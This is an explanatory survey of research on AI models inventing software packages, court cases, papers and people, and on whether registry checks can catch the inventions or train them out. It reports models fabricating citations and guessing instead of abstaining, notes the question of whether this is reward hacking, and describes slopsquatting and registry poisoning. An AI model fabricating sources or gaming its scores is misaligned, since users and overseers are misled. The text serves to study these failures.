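# Invented packages, sources and people: AI claims that something exists, and whether checking them can train honesty

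## What an existence claim is and how it can be checked

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, sometimes name things that do not exist. A model may tell a programmer to install a software package that nobody has published, or draft a legal brief that cites a case no court decided. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing such a brief. Researchers usually class these errors as "hallucination", a loose term for plausible but false output.

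A false claim that something exists is often easier to check than most other false statements, because somebody keeps a list of the real things. PyPI lists public Python packages, and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, holds some 18 million case citations. A program can quickly look up a name in either. Researchers disagree about whether developers can use such lookups to train models not to invent things.

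An existence claim is a statement, often only implied, that a named package, function, work, case, person or address exists. An invented item is something a model names that did not exist at the time (the timing matters because someone may create it later). A misdescribed source is a real source that a model cites with wrong details, or for something that isn't in it. A registry is a list where people can look up a name, such as PyPI or npm for packages, Crossref for scholarly papers, and CourtListener for US cases. An existence check means looking up a name in a registry, or running code that uses it, to see whether the item exists. A false alarm is a check result that wrongly classifies a real item as invented.

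### Claims that nobody states

Models usually imply that a package exists rather than state it. They write an install command, `pip install` followed by a name, which makes sense only if there is a package of that name to fetch. A footnote likewise implies that the paper it cites exists. Philosophers of language call this presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists names and definite descriptions ("the prime minister of...") among the expressions that carry one. The usual test is whether the presupposition survives when one denies the sentence or turns it into a question. "The 2019 trial found no benefit" and "Did the 2019 trial find a benefit?" both presuppose that there was a trial.

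Philosophers disagree about whether a statement about a trial that never took place is false. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because it includes the false claim that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such a sentence can be neither true nor false. The dispute makes little difference to someone checking a model's output, because on either view there is no point in asking whether the model summarised the trial correctly until one knows that the trial took place.

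*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with more than 60,000 plausible names of things that do not exist, so any information a model gives about one of them is wrong by definition. On average, the six models tested accepted the thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what its name means. These percentages do not carry over to packages and citations, because there the model usually supplies the name, whereas in this test the user does. But the results do show that a model can deny that something exists when asked outright and still describe it when the question assumes it exists.

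### Four claims in one court citation

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces a citation from a real court filing: *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, at 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003). The numbers mean that the opinion begins on page 309 of volume 217 of a series called Federal Rules Decisions, and that the relevant passage is on page 322. The brackets give the court, a federal trial court in New York, and the year. The filing attributed to the opinion a sentence beginning "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance". A lawyer who files this has made four claims:

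1. The case exists.
2. The details are right: the name, volume, page, court and year belong together, and page 322 is the right page.
3. The opinion says what the filing reports.
4. What it says supports the argument.

CourtListener's lookup service deals with the question of existence. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, presented it as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal documents. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents how it works. A user sends either a block of text, from which the program extracts the citations, or a volume, a series and a page. For each citation the service returns a status code: 200 if it finds the case, 404 if the citation is well formed but matches nothing in the database, and 300 if it matches several cases. (The abbreviation "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii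 or New York, and two of the three have a case at that spot.)

A match also returns the case's name, which a program can compare with the name in the citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where the case is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Comparing the names will catch this error but not a wrong page within the right case, because the lookup matches a citation to a case and not to a passage.

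The *Zubulake* citation would pass a lookup, because the case exists and the reference is accurate. But the quoted words do not appear in the opinion, and a person or program needs the full text to discover that. A text search is enough to check a quotation, but checking a paraphrase, or whether the passage supports the argument, requires reading the text.

To measure how hard it is for models to tell whether a cited text supports a point, Verma altered genuine citations and tested fourteen model configurations on them. The models caught 93–100% of the alterations that swapped in an unrelated case, but when only the page number within the same case had changed, they caught 37–61% of the alterations in court opinions. The question is not entirely clear-cut for people either. On a small sample, three legal analysts agreed with the intended answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

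Some scoring schemes build the difference in. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, give each citation a score for existence (E), for fidelity to the source (F) and for applicability to the argument (A), and multiply them:

citation score = E × F × A

For a court case, E (existence) is 1 if the case turns up and 0 if it does not. An invented case scores zero overall, whatever F and A are. F and A can also be 0.5, for labels such as "partially supports", and someone has to judge which label fits. Even existence is not always yes or no, since an expired statute gets 0.5 for E.

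### What one can look up, and where

The kinds of invented item differ a good deal in how easily one can check them.

| Invented item | What to look up | Where | Is the check automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software package | The name in the install command | The registry's full list, such as PyPI (Python) or npm (JavaScript) | Yes |
| Function, parameter or API call (a request to another program) | The name, within the library or service that should provide it | The library itself, by running the code, or its documentation | Mostly, but some errors need interpreting |
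| Paper | The DOI (a permanent identifier) or the title, then authors, venue and year | Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed, Semantic Scholar | A match is automatic; a missing match needs a person |
| US court case | Volume, series and page, then the case name | CourtListener, or Westlaw by subscription | Yes, if the citation has a volume and page |
| Person | The name together with the field and the employer | No general registry; web searches | No |
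| Web address | The address itself | The live web, then the Wayback Machine, an archive of old pages | Yes, but "never existed" is only a likely verdict |

Claims that a package exists are the most straightforward to check. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) call it a package hallucination when a model recommends a package that is in no public registry. They searched models' answers for install commands, asked the models which packages the code needed, and compared every name with the registry's master list, counting any name not on the list as invented. The registries' openness also creates a risk, since anybody can register a missing name and wait for people to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

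A function can be checked against its library, just as a package can be checked against a registry. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) looks for code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. One model passed a `punctuation_pattern` setting to `CountVectorizer`, a real word-counting tool that has no such setting. Python stops with an error when it runs code like this, but it can stop with the same type of error for other reasons. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected a sample by hand, they traced over a third of the apparent inventions in two of their three problem sets to ambiguous tasks.

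Checking whether a paper exists means searching the published literature. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) calls this an open-world lookup. No single database covers all the literature, so finding nothing is weaker evidence that a paper doesn't exist than it is for a package.

Claims that a person exists are even harder to check. Claude models repeatedly use the name "Elena Vasquez" when they make up an expert, and there are certainly real people with that name. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, therefore searched for the name, field and affiliation together, and treated a person as invented only if nobody matched all three.

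A program can do the whole check on a web address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, request the page and, if it does not load, search the Wayback Machine for an old copy. A copy shows that the page was real and has since gone offline. If there is none, they class the address as hallucinated. A real page that went offline before anyone archived it would also fail both checks, so *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a similar procedure, calls such addresses likely rather than definite inventions.

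### Where invention shades into misdescription

Researchers draw the line between an invented item and a misdescribed source in different places. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examine two references from one published paper. The first has a title that matches nothing in the literature and a starting page on which no article in that volume begins. The second has a real title, but three wrong authors and the wrong year. Denny and colleagues call both hallucinated, but under the definitions above, the first is an invented item and the second is a misdescribed source.

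*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two failures. *CiteAnchor* (2026) allows the year to be off by one or two but counts a real title with the wrong authors as fake. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated unless an authoritative source matches its title, authors, identifier, venue and year. A reference whose only error is a year off by one is therefore real under *CiteAnchor*'s rule but hallucinated under *CiteAudit*'s, read literally. Two studies using different definitions can correctly report different rates of "fake citations" for the same set of references.

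### Errors with nothing to look up

If a model gives the wrong year for a battle, the battle and the year are both real, but the model has wrongly connected them. To find the error, somebody has to locate a source on the battle and read it. (Publication years are an exception, because the registry entry for a paper includes one.) Detecting a bad summary takes more work, since one has to compare two texts and decide which omissions matter. Faulty reasoning may contain no false names or dates.

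*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) groups errors differently. It puts made-up dates with made-up names and citations because each sits in particular words that a detector can flag, while a false claim may spread over a whole sentence. This grouping makes sense for a detector, but there is still no registry for checking dates.

Not everything a program can check is an existence claim. A program can find a syntax error in code without consulting a registry, and Miranda-Pena and colleagues exclude syntax errors from their definition of hallucination because such errors are more like grammar mistakes.

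### How models produce names, and how developers train them

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model produces a package name or a case citation as a series of tokens, just as it produces the rest of the sentence. This procedure does not consult a registry unless developers connect the model to a search tool or restrict which tokens it may produce.

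The model gets its probabilities from training. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training shifts it towards answers that people or other models rated higher. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Developers sometimes skip stages or use them in a different order.

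The score used to train a model can come from a human, another model or an automatic check. A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. A familiar example is scoring a program by whether it passes a set of tests. An existence check could also supply such a score, but the training would then depend on the registry being correct. In oracle poisoning, someone corrupts the registry by registering an invented name, so the check counts the name as real and the model is rewarded for inventing it.

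A model that has no real package or paper to offer can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Common scoring rules discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard training and evaluation reward guessing in this way, and Naboulsi designed his experiments to complement that argument.

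Abstention is only useful if the model does it selectively. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most often on made-up names tended to abstain more often on real ones.

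## Four views on what to do about invented packages, sources and people

Most of what researchers have written about how to deal with invented packages and citations supports one of four views:

1. Invented items are a separate problem, and narrow enough to solve.
2. They are guesses like any other, and models will go on guessing for as long as developers reward it.
3. The place to catch them is outside the model, where a program can compare its output with a list of real names.
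4. Existence is the wrong thing to check, because a real item can still be the wrong one.

One person can hold several of these views. Adam Kalai co-wrote the 2023 paper that proposed studying invented references as a subject in their own right, and later led the work that explains them as ordinary guesses. Mirac Suzgun, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, worked on a study of legal research tools, which counts a real case cited for the wrong point as a hallucination.

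### A separate problem that a program can mark

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) called invented book and article references the "model organism" of hallucination research, by analogy with the fruit fly in biology. The researchers chose them because a program can sort real references from invented ones with little error, which is much harder to do with loosely worded facts. Titles don't change and publishers put them online, so a real title has probably appeared in the model's training text, and a search engine will probably find it. Researchers also already know how to look up a paper.

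Their experiment tested whether a model can tell its own invented references from real ones without looking anything up. They picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models for five existing titles per topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. To label the titles, they searched the web for each one in quotation marks and counted it as invented if the search engine, Bing, returned nothing. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with Bing on all 100, and the other three on 99 each. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the largest of three Llama 2 models 66.2%. (These were 2023 models working from memory, so the rates are no guide to a current model with a search tool.)

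They then put two kinds of question to the model that had produced each title. The direct question was whether the reference exists, and they worded it in three ways: on its own, with a note that a language model had produced the reference, and with that note and also other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of "yes" answers was the title's score.

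An indirect question asks who wrote the work. The model answered it three times in separate sessions, so it could not see its earlier answers. The same model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the average was the score. Agrawal and colleagues took this idea from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. Two people making up a story may both say yes to "Was he holding a gun?", but they are less likely to invent the same description of the gun. In one example, a model confirmed that a survey paper existed, then gave author lists with no names in common.

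Agrawal and colleagues measured how well the scores separated real titles from invented ones using the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real title has a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the best direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question scored higher than all the direct ones. Averaging the two kinds of score gave the best result for every model. The questions worked badly on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models, and worst on the smallest.

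Some of the failures came from invented titles that resembled real ones. One title GPT-4 produced was that of a real textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*, with a few extra words. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 named the textbook's authors, Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, every time, so its answers were consistent even though the book does not exist. The opposite error also occurred when a model produced a real title but could not name its authors.

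Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model "can be said to 'know' when it is hallucinating references". They suggested that the fault may therefore lie in how models generate text, and thought it less clear that training has to change. They did not argue for training models on existence checks, though this view takes its slogan from their paper. An AUC of 0.88 shows that questioning a model can bring out information that separates most real titles from most invented ones. This is weaker than "know" suggests, because it doesn't show that the model was using that information when it wrote the title. They also called their method "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and noted that anyone who only wants to catch fake references would do better to consult an index.

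Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, argue for training models not to invent software packages. Their answer key is the Python registry, where "a name either resolves against the PyPI index or does not", so a program can mark a model's output without a human labeller. The error is also limited to a few identifiable words. If a model writes a good program that calls for one invented package, only the tokens of that package's name are wrong, and training can make them less likely while leaving the rest of the answer roughly unchanged. The paper does not cover errors that spread over a whole clause. Spracklen and colleagues expect their approach to suit other fields with a definite answer key, such as bibliographic databases and API specifications.

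Agrawal and colleagues study invented references as biologists study fruit flies, to learn things that apply more widely. This works only if invented references resemble other hallucinations, and they list testing this as future work. Spracklen and colleagues, by contrast, want their training to change what the model does with package names and almost nothing else. Such a model would invent fewer packages, but their results give no reason to expect it to become more honest about anything else.

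### Guesses like any other

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations "need not be mysterious", and they illustrate them with two questions about Kalai. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, all three made one up. ChatGPT placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007, and none had the right year.

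The same thing probably went wrong with the made-up dissertations and the wrong birthdays, although only the dissertations are invented items. In both cases, a model that lacked the answer produced something that looked like one.

Kalai and colleagues compare a model that guesses to a student who bluffs in an exam that gives nothing for a blank. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so models are "always in 'test-taking' mode".

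They propose changing the scoring. A question might come with an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, so answering beats "I don't know" on average only above that level.

They also doubt that another specialised test for hallucination would be enough, which challenges anyone who treats invented items as a separate target. If a model begins too many answers with "Certainly", developers can add one test for that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers its scores on almost every other test. Their argument also applies to code. A program that needs an invented package will usually fail its tests and score zero, but a model also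 scores zero if it answers that it knows of no suitable package, so trying a plausible name doesn't lower its score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured this trade-off on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This check resembles Agrawal's indirect question but applies to facts of every kind. With this check, all four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the one with fewer errors. The result also supports treating invented references as one case of a wider problem, since much the same check helps with both.

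On this view, models do not have to hallucinate, because they "can abstain when uncertain", according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper. Abstaining would stop a model from inventing a package, but the programmer would still have to find a real one. New scoring rules also only work if developers adopt them, which is why Kalai and colleagues call their proposal "socio-technical".

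### Let a program do the checking

In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the same fact as Spracklen and colleagues but reach a different conclusion. PyPI publishes a complete list of its packages, so whether a name is valid "is decidable". If a program can check this exactly, there is little point in teaching a model to estimate whether a name is valid.

Their program, PackMonitor, follows the model's output as it is written. When an install command begins, the program blocks any token that could not lead to a name on the list, so the model cannot finish an invented name. PackMonitor does not change the trained model. The rate of invented names in these commands falls to zero if the list is correct and complete.

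Liu and colleagues object to the alternatives. Training reduces the rate of invented names but doesn't bring it to zero, and it can make a model worse at writing code. The training examples also go out of date as people publish new packages. Asking a model to check its own answer often fails when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a check matters most. Attackers can still use the remaining invented names for slopsquatting, so a low rate is less acceptable here than it might be for ordinary errors.

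Spracklen and colleagues reply that an outside check leaves the model as prone to invention as before. The check must also run on every answer, with access to the registry each time, and a model asked to try again may invent another name. The last point is a fair objection to a filter that rejects an answer and asks for a new one, but it doesn't apply to PackMonitor, which stops the model from completing an invented name.

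The others are stronger, because a check protects only what it covers. PackMonitor checks names that follow `pip install`, but does not yet cover a requirements file, the text file in which a Python project lists the packages it needs. A model trained to invent fewer names would invent fewer in both. Even so, Spracklen and colleagues say their training "does not replace inference-time verification", meaning a check made while the model is in use. They would keep the outside check, and dispute only that it makes training unnecessary.

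The argument for checking outside the model is strongest for packages, because it depends on a complete list, and no such list exists for papers or people. Even with a perfect list, a model that PackMonitor has steered away from an invented name must finish with some listed name, and the list does not show which package suits the task.

### Real but wrong

LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised its AI research tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Such tools search a database of real legal documents, then write an answer from what they find. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this tool and two from its rival Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

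The advertisement and the result may differ partly because each side counts different things as hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or "a false assertion that a source supports a proposition", even if it links to a real case. In a trial run before the main test, they saw the LexisNexis tool present the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, a 1992 ruling on abortion, as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Checking that *Casey* exists would not catch this error, and a lawyer who relied on the answer would be arguing from a rule that no longer applies.

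Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, make a similar point about packages. They studied small models that programmers can run themselves, and built a detector that looks up each name on PyPI and then examines the details of any package it finds, such as whether the entry links to a code repository. About half the names it flagged were already on PyPI. One was `pil`, which is easily confused with Pillow, an image library that programmers install as `pillow` but import as `PIL`. "A simple 404 check alone cannot find those hallucinations", they write, because such a check only tests whether a package exists. They did not inspect every flagged package, so some may be small but honest projects.

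A package that was on PyPI when the model named it doesn't count as an invented item, even if an attacker planted it there. The objection to defining invented items by whether they exist is that it leaves out these packages, even though a user who installs one is worse off than a user whose command fails.

These examples show that checking existence is not enough, but they don't show that existence is the wrong thing to check. A lookup would have caught the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. The objection matters more when developers turn the check into a training score. If a model's score depends only on whether its citations exist, a real but irrelevant case gets the same score as one that supports the argument. Spracklen and colleagues accept a similar limitation for packages, since their check confirms that a name is on PyPI but "not that the package is used correctly".

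### Where the views part

These remedies are largely compatible. A developer could change how tests are scored, train on a registry, check install commands, and have a person read the sources. But the people quoted here disagree on five points that affect how much weight each remedy deserves.

Liu and colleagues use PyPI's list alone to decide whether a package name is valid. Raj and Sahu think a listed name needs further checks, because an attacker may have registered it. With papers, even checking whether one exists is uncertain. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge whether citations were real, and found that during periods when its searches worked badly, it failed to confirm works that do exist. His rates of invention for those periods are therefore upper bounds.

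**Do invented items have a cause of their own?** Kalai and colleagues say that the guessing, at least, has no separate cause. Naboulsi tested whether post-training teaches models to produce citations because an answer with sources looks better supported to anyone who doesn't check them. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invention in post-trained models. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if the models were simply doing as the user asked, and Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". If the hypothesis is right, a rule that rewards abstention might not be enough, because the scoring would also have to stop favouring citations that only look good.

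**Does training work, and does it carry over?** Spracklen and colleagues report that training removes most invented package names from the models they trained. Liu and colleagues reply that an attacker can still register the names that remain. The hope of training honesty through existence checks also depends on whether a model trained on packages would invent fewer papers, or admit more often that it doesn't know a birthday. A method designed to leave everything else about the model unchanged is a poor test of this.

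**Is an outside check enough?** An outside check can be enough for a package name in an install command, if the list it is checked against is good. Kalai and colleagues doubt that giving models a search tool is enough in general, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing than by saying it found nothing. The legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had access to a database of real documents and still misreported the law.

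**Is the risk different?** Spracklen and colleagues think invented packages pose a different risk from other errors because an attacker can register the invented name, which is called slopsquatting. A wrong birthday gives an attacker no such opening. They write that "hallucination rate is a measure of attack-surface volume". In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues instead tie the harm of an error to how the answer is used, so a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. The lift error can kill someone even though everything it names exists, so a developer who ranked errors by harm would not put all the invented items at the top.

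## What a registry lookup can and cannot prove

Finding a paper in a database proves that the paper exists, but failing to find it proves that it doesn't exist only if the database would have contained it. Karl Popper made a similar point in 1934 about scientific statements of the form "there is such a thing" that set no limit of place or time. One example is enough to verify such a statement, but no failed search can refute it, because the thing may be somewhere nobody has looked. "There is a paper with this title" is a statement of this kind. But if someone falsely claims that an article with this title begins on page 36 of a particular volume, anybody with the volume can refute the claim by turning to that page.

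In computer science, the closed-world assumption treats a database as complete, so anything it doesn't list is taken to be false. Raymond Reiter formalised the assumption in 1978. People read railway timetables this way. If a timetable shows no train at 9.15, they conclude that there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, something missing from the database may still be true.

The closed-world assumption comes closest to holding for PyPI and npm, because install commands fetch packages from them by default and fail if the name is not listed. Even so, an unlisted name may belong to a company's internal package. Crossref and OpenAlex describe papers published elsewhere, and CourtListener collects opinions issued by courts, so all three can miss real items, and there is no general registry of people.

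### Why package checks still go wrong

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov repeated the package experiment of Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models. Early versions of the paper compared the models' package names with saved lists from 2025. When Churilov checked the names again in November 2026 against the live registries, every model's measured rate of invention fell by about a fifth.

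For Claude Haiku 4.5, the old method counted 1,394 mentions of invented packages and the new one 1,098. Of the 296 mentions Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages. A Python package can have one name for installing and another for use inside a program, as with Pillow, which programmers import as `PIL`. A checker that looks up the import name may find no such package and report correct code as an invention. Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Eleven could not be settled, and one was a spelling variant of a real package.

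If a model tells the user to install a package under its import name, and no package has that name, Churilov counts the name as invented even though the import name is real. This is because the install command looks for exactly the name it is given. JavaScript has similar cases, in which a name refers to real code but not to a package. For example, `@ember/service` is a module that comes inside the main package of Ember, a web framework, and npm has no separate package of that name. All five models treated names of this kind as packages.

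The date of the check can also cause errors in both directions. Of the 2,464 names Churilov looked up, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when a model named them, although the old method had counted them as invented. Another 25 did not exist when the models named them but had been registered by November, so a check made only then would have wrongly shown them as real. Churilov therefore compared the date each package appeared with the date the model named it.

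A registry lookup can also return something other than a yes or no. A server may be overloaded, or a project page may exist with no files on it. When npm removes a malicious package, it can leave a placeholder under the same name. Churilov queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four results agreed. He probably still counted some real packages as invented, because his table for matching import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common ones.

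Liu and colleagues, who built PackMonitor, hold that the validity of a package name "is decidable", and these errors don't undermine that view. They came from stale lists and from looking up the wrong string, and both problems can be fixed. PackMonitor also acts only on install commands, where the import-name problem does not arise. But published rates of package hallucination depend on how current the list is and which string is looked up, and a correction of a fifth is large for what should be the easiest kind of item to check.

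### Papers that a database misses

Indexes of research papers are incomplete. Denny and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, a large index of research, for 904 references that an earlier automatic match had failed to link to a publication. They found no matching title for 239. They treated these only as candidates for a manual search, since an unusual format or a gap in the index can also prevent a match.

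The records can also be wrong. In another part of the study, Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the cited paper. For 229 of them, the published PDF had the correct reference, and the mistake was in the publisher's stored copy of the reference list, which had often dropped an "et al." or otherwise changed the listed authors.

Naboulsi measured how much such problems affect an automatic check. A program compared 40,840 citations from language models with five databases: Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed and CourtListener. Semantic Scholar was not fully available, which could only make more real works look doubtful. The program labelled 21.7% of the citations real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. Naboulsi also labelled a separate sample of 50 citations from a pilot study by hand, without seeing the program's labels. Database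 lookup agreed with the hand labels only 46% of the time.

That sample contained 44 real works. Lookup was wrong on 27 citations, so it must have failed to confirm a real work at least 21 times. Naboulsi then added a language model that could search the web, and agreement rose to 96%, only 8 points above what a program would have scored by answering "real" every time.

A harder test used 150 citations from the main experiment, chosen to include more fabricated ones. The combined system was right about 72% of the time, after weighting for how the sample was drawn, compared with 55% for always answering "real". When the language model classified a citation as fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60 cases. One person labelled all the citations, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed.

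Naboulsi found that a match can mislead too. Only 12 of 20 citations confirmed by the databases passed a manual check. This is consistent with the logic at the start of this section, because a match proves that some record fits the program's search, but that record may describe a different work from the one cited. Naboulsi counts a citation as fabricated if its identifier leads to a different real paper, or if it combines one paper's title with another's authors, so some of the eight failures may be misdescribed sources rather than invented ones.

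### How well citation checkers perform

Conferences and publishers now use programs to screen reference lists. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested such programs in *HALLMARK* on 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 were real, and most of the real ones cited papers from major machine learning conferences. They made most of the others by altering real references or asking a model to invent new ones, and collected some from published papers. The 14 kinds of error range from a DOI that leads nowhere to a title that is wrong by a word or two. Many of the faulty references describe real sources incorrectly, so the results don't only measure how well the programs detect invented papers.

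We can judge a checker by the share of bad references it catches and by its false-alarm rate, the share of good references it flags. A program that only tests whether the DOI works caught 21.8% of the bad references and flagged 4.3% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory without a search tool, caught 90.6% and flagged 15.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many, 91.1%, but flagged 70.2% of the good references, so its verdict was weak evidence of whether a reference was good or bad.

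Models working from memory do especially badly on recent papers. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Many of these papers were not in its training data, and it tended to flag papers it didn't recognize.

The search tools that Kim and colleagues tried increased false alarms. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv (a repository of papers that authors post themselves), it caught 96.7% of the bad references instead of 83.7%, but it also flagged 47.8% of the good ones. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool more than tripled its false-alarm rate. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. They were making the closed-world assumption, that whatever isn't listed doesn't exist, but a real paper is often missing from one of the three databases.

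Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases all lack it or if its details conflict with a record, and passing doubtful cases to a person. Their own program works roughly like this, but it passes doubtful cases to a language model instead. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught 99.0% of invented references and flagged 3.7% of real ones. They developed the program alongside the benchmark and present these figures as an upper bound. When they audited their own answer key, they also had to reclassify 27 papers as real.

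*CiteAudit* tests checkers on two collections of references. One has 3,586 real references and 2,500 that the researchers falsified. The other comes from actual manuscripts and has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones that were already there. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the bad references in each collection, and the researchers take this as evidence that the artificial collection represents real manuscripts well.

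The false alarms don't support that conclusion. GPTZero flagged 17% of the good references in the artificial collection but 47% of those from real manuscripts. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 0% and 48%. The artificial collection started from clean, official records, whereas references in manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted. *CiteAudit*'s own system, which searches the web and then scholarly sources before giving a verdict, caught 95% of the fake references in the manuscripts and flagged 5% of the good ones.

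### How many flagged references are real?

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but most references in most papers are real, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 references, of which 1% are invented. There are then 100 invented references and 9,900 real ones. Using the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7:

invented references caught = 100 × 0.906 ≈ 91

real references flagged = 9,900 × 0.154 ≈ 1,525

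The editor receives 1,616 flags, and 94% of them are on real references. The same calculation for other checkers gives:

| Checker | Tested by | Invented references caught (of 100) | Real references flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flagged references that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | *CiteAudit*, manuscripts | 72 | 4,654 | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | Kim and colleagues | 97 | 4,732 | 98% |
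| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | Kim and colleagues | 91 | 1,525 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | Kim and colleagues | 48 | 495 | 91% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | *CiteAudit*, manuscripts | 95 | 511 | 84% |
| Kim and colleagues' program with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues | 99 | 366 | 79% |

These figures are rough because both benchmarks mix invented papers with misdescribed ones, and a checker may do better or worse on inventions alone. But the false-alarm rate matters far more here than the share of inventions caught. Even a checker that caught every invention would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% for half its flags to be right, and no checker in the table has a rate near that low.

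The share of flags that are wrong falls as invented references become more common. If half the references were invented, which is roughly what Agrawal and colleagues found when GPT-4 listed titles from memory in 2023, about 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right. Flags are therefore more reliable for a developer scoring the raw output of a model that often invents references than for an editor screening papers. But the checker would still mark down 15% of the real papers the model cited. If those were mostly papers that databases cover badly, the training would teach the model to prefer well-indexed papers as well as real ones.

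Two conferences that checked references automatically did not treat a missing match as proof that a reference was invented. ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, checked submissions with a system that used bibliographic databases and web search. The organisers report that it wrongly flagged a significant number of real references, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper. The conference therefore had at least three people review each paper with flagged references before rejecting it, and authors could appeal. The organisers of ACL, a conference on language technology, had human experts review every citation that their system flagged in accepted papers in 2026.

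### Court cases behind paywalls

Limited access to court decisions makes US case citations hard to check, even though the volume and page they give should make them easier to refute than a bare title. Naboulsi left state courts out of the experiment because CourtListener's coverage of their unreported decisions is incomplete. Of the federal case citations, 9.37% were still unverifiable after both the database lookup and the language model's web search, compared with 0.10% for general academic papers and 0.15% for medical ones.

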